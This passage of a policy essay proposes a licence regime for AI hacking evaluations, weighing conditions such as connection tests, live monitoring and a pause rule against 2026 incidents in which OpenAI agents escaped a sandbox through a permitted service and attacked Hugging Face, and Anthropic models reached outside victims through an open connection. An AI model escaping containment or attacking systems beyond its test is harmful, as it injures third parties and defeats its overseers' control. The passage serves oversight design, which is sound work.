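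American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens work under something close to a facility licence. A laboratory registers its premises, staff and the pathogens it will use for up to three years. It can then run most experiments without further permission, but needs separate approval for a short list of especially risky ones, such as making certain pathogens resistant to drugs. An AI regulator could similarly let a licensed developer run hacking evaluations in sealed networks as often as it liked, but require separate approval to connect an agent to the live internet.

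Registration is the least burdensome form, but it would still require a company to know which high-risk evaluations it is running. In July, OpenAI did not know everything it had running. However, a register would not have revealed that Irregular's environments had a live connection, because the companies themselves believed they did not.

Insurance appeals to people who distrust regulators. Dillingham mentions proposals for premiums based on risk audits, as in the nuclear industry. An insurer that expects to pay for a break-in has good reason to inspect the sandbox. Lorica asks how anyone would set the price, given that the risks are hard to measure and have almost no history. Victims also can't claim for an attack they don't know about, and some of Anthropic's victims didn't know. Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims, but it would work much better alongside a duty to notify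 them than as a substitute for permission.

Dillingham argues that no one-time review is enough and wants continuous expert oversight inside the laboratories. One draft federal bill would have independent auditors visit twice a year, which Dillingham considers far too seldom when capabilities jump every couple of months. On that view, a licence is useful mainly because it gives inspectors the right to keep coming back.

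### An illustration: a programme licence for hacking evaluations

A hypothetical licence could cover any evaluation in which a frontier model, with some of its safeguards off, is instructed to break into a computer system. The developer and any contractor that builds the test environments would both need the licence. The regulator would have to approve or reject a first application within 30 days. The licence would last a year and allow unlimited tests within its conditions.

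The table estimates what each condition would have done about the attack on Hugging Face and the three incidents that Anthropic found in July.

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reach the internet from every environment before the first run | Missed it. The agents escaped through unknown flaws in a permitted service | Probably prevented all three. The connection was open |
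| Copy software into the sandbox, and allow no service that can itself reach the internet | Probably prevented it | Missed them. The connection was a mistake, so the companies would have believed they were complying |
| Block every address that is not on a list of permitted targets | Missed it, unless the block also covered the software service | Probably prevented all three |
| Supervise a small first batch of runs for each new model | Might have prevented it, since many agents misbehaved | Missed them. Only six runs in 141,006 went wrong |
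| Monitor every run live, with alerts to staff on duty | Probably shortened it, and might have prevented the breach of Hugging Face | Probably shortened them from months to a day or less |
| Pause when an agent crosses a barrier, and restart only when someone outside the team has approved the repair | Probably prevented it | Missed them. Nobody knew that a model had crossed one |
| Search old records every month | Missed it. The attack lasted days | Probably shortened the time to discovery from months to weeks |

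Probably no single condition in the table would have prevented both companies' incidents. The connection test is the cheapest, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. Of the conditions, the pause rule would have helped Hugging Face the most, but it would not have helped Anthropic's victims. A regulator that studied only one company before writing its licence would have left out the condition that the other needed.

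The pause rule matters because it removes the choice to continue a run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Under the licence, their discovery of the message board would have stopped the run automatically. Requiring approval to restart is equally important, since agents were back on the internet within about a day of OpenAI's restart in July. An outside approver might also have wrongly accepted the repair, so the evidence supports nothing stronger than "probably".

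A regulator might also consider requiring testers to leave more safeguards on. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. But a rule against removing safeguards would defeat the purpose of many tests, and it would not eliminate the danger. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have taken part. A better condition would let testers switch off only the safeguards that interfere with the measurement and require them to name those safeguards.

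Every condition in the table could instead be an ordinary legal duty, enforced by fines without a licence. That would be quicker to introduce and would avoid the 30-day wait. But with a licence, somebody outside the company reads the plan while it can still change, and the regulator can withdraw permission afterwards. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did. Similarly, losing permission to test its next model would affect a developer that earns billions of dollars a quarter far more than a $1 million fine.

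For the small class of tests that this licence covers, those two advantages seem worth a month's wait once a year. They would not justify the wait for evaluations in general, most of which need only registration. The conditions will also become outdated quickly. Singer and colleagues warn that governments that act too early risk entrenching ineffective policies, and this list is early because it draws on two companies' mistakes in one summer. The regulator should be able to rewrite the conditions without new legislation, and the law that creates the licence should expire after a few years unless legislators vote to keep it.
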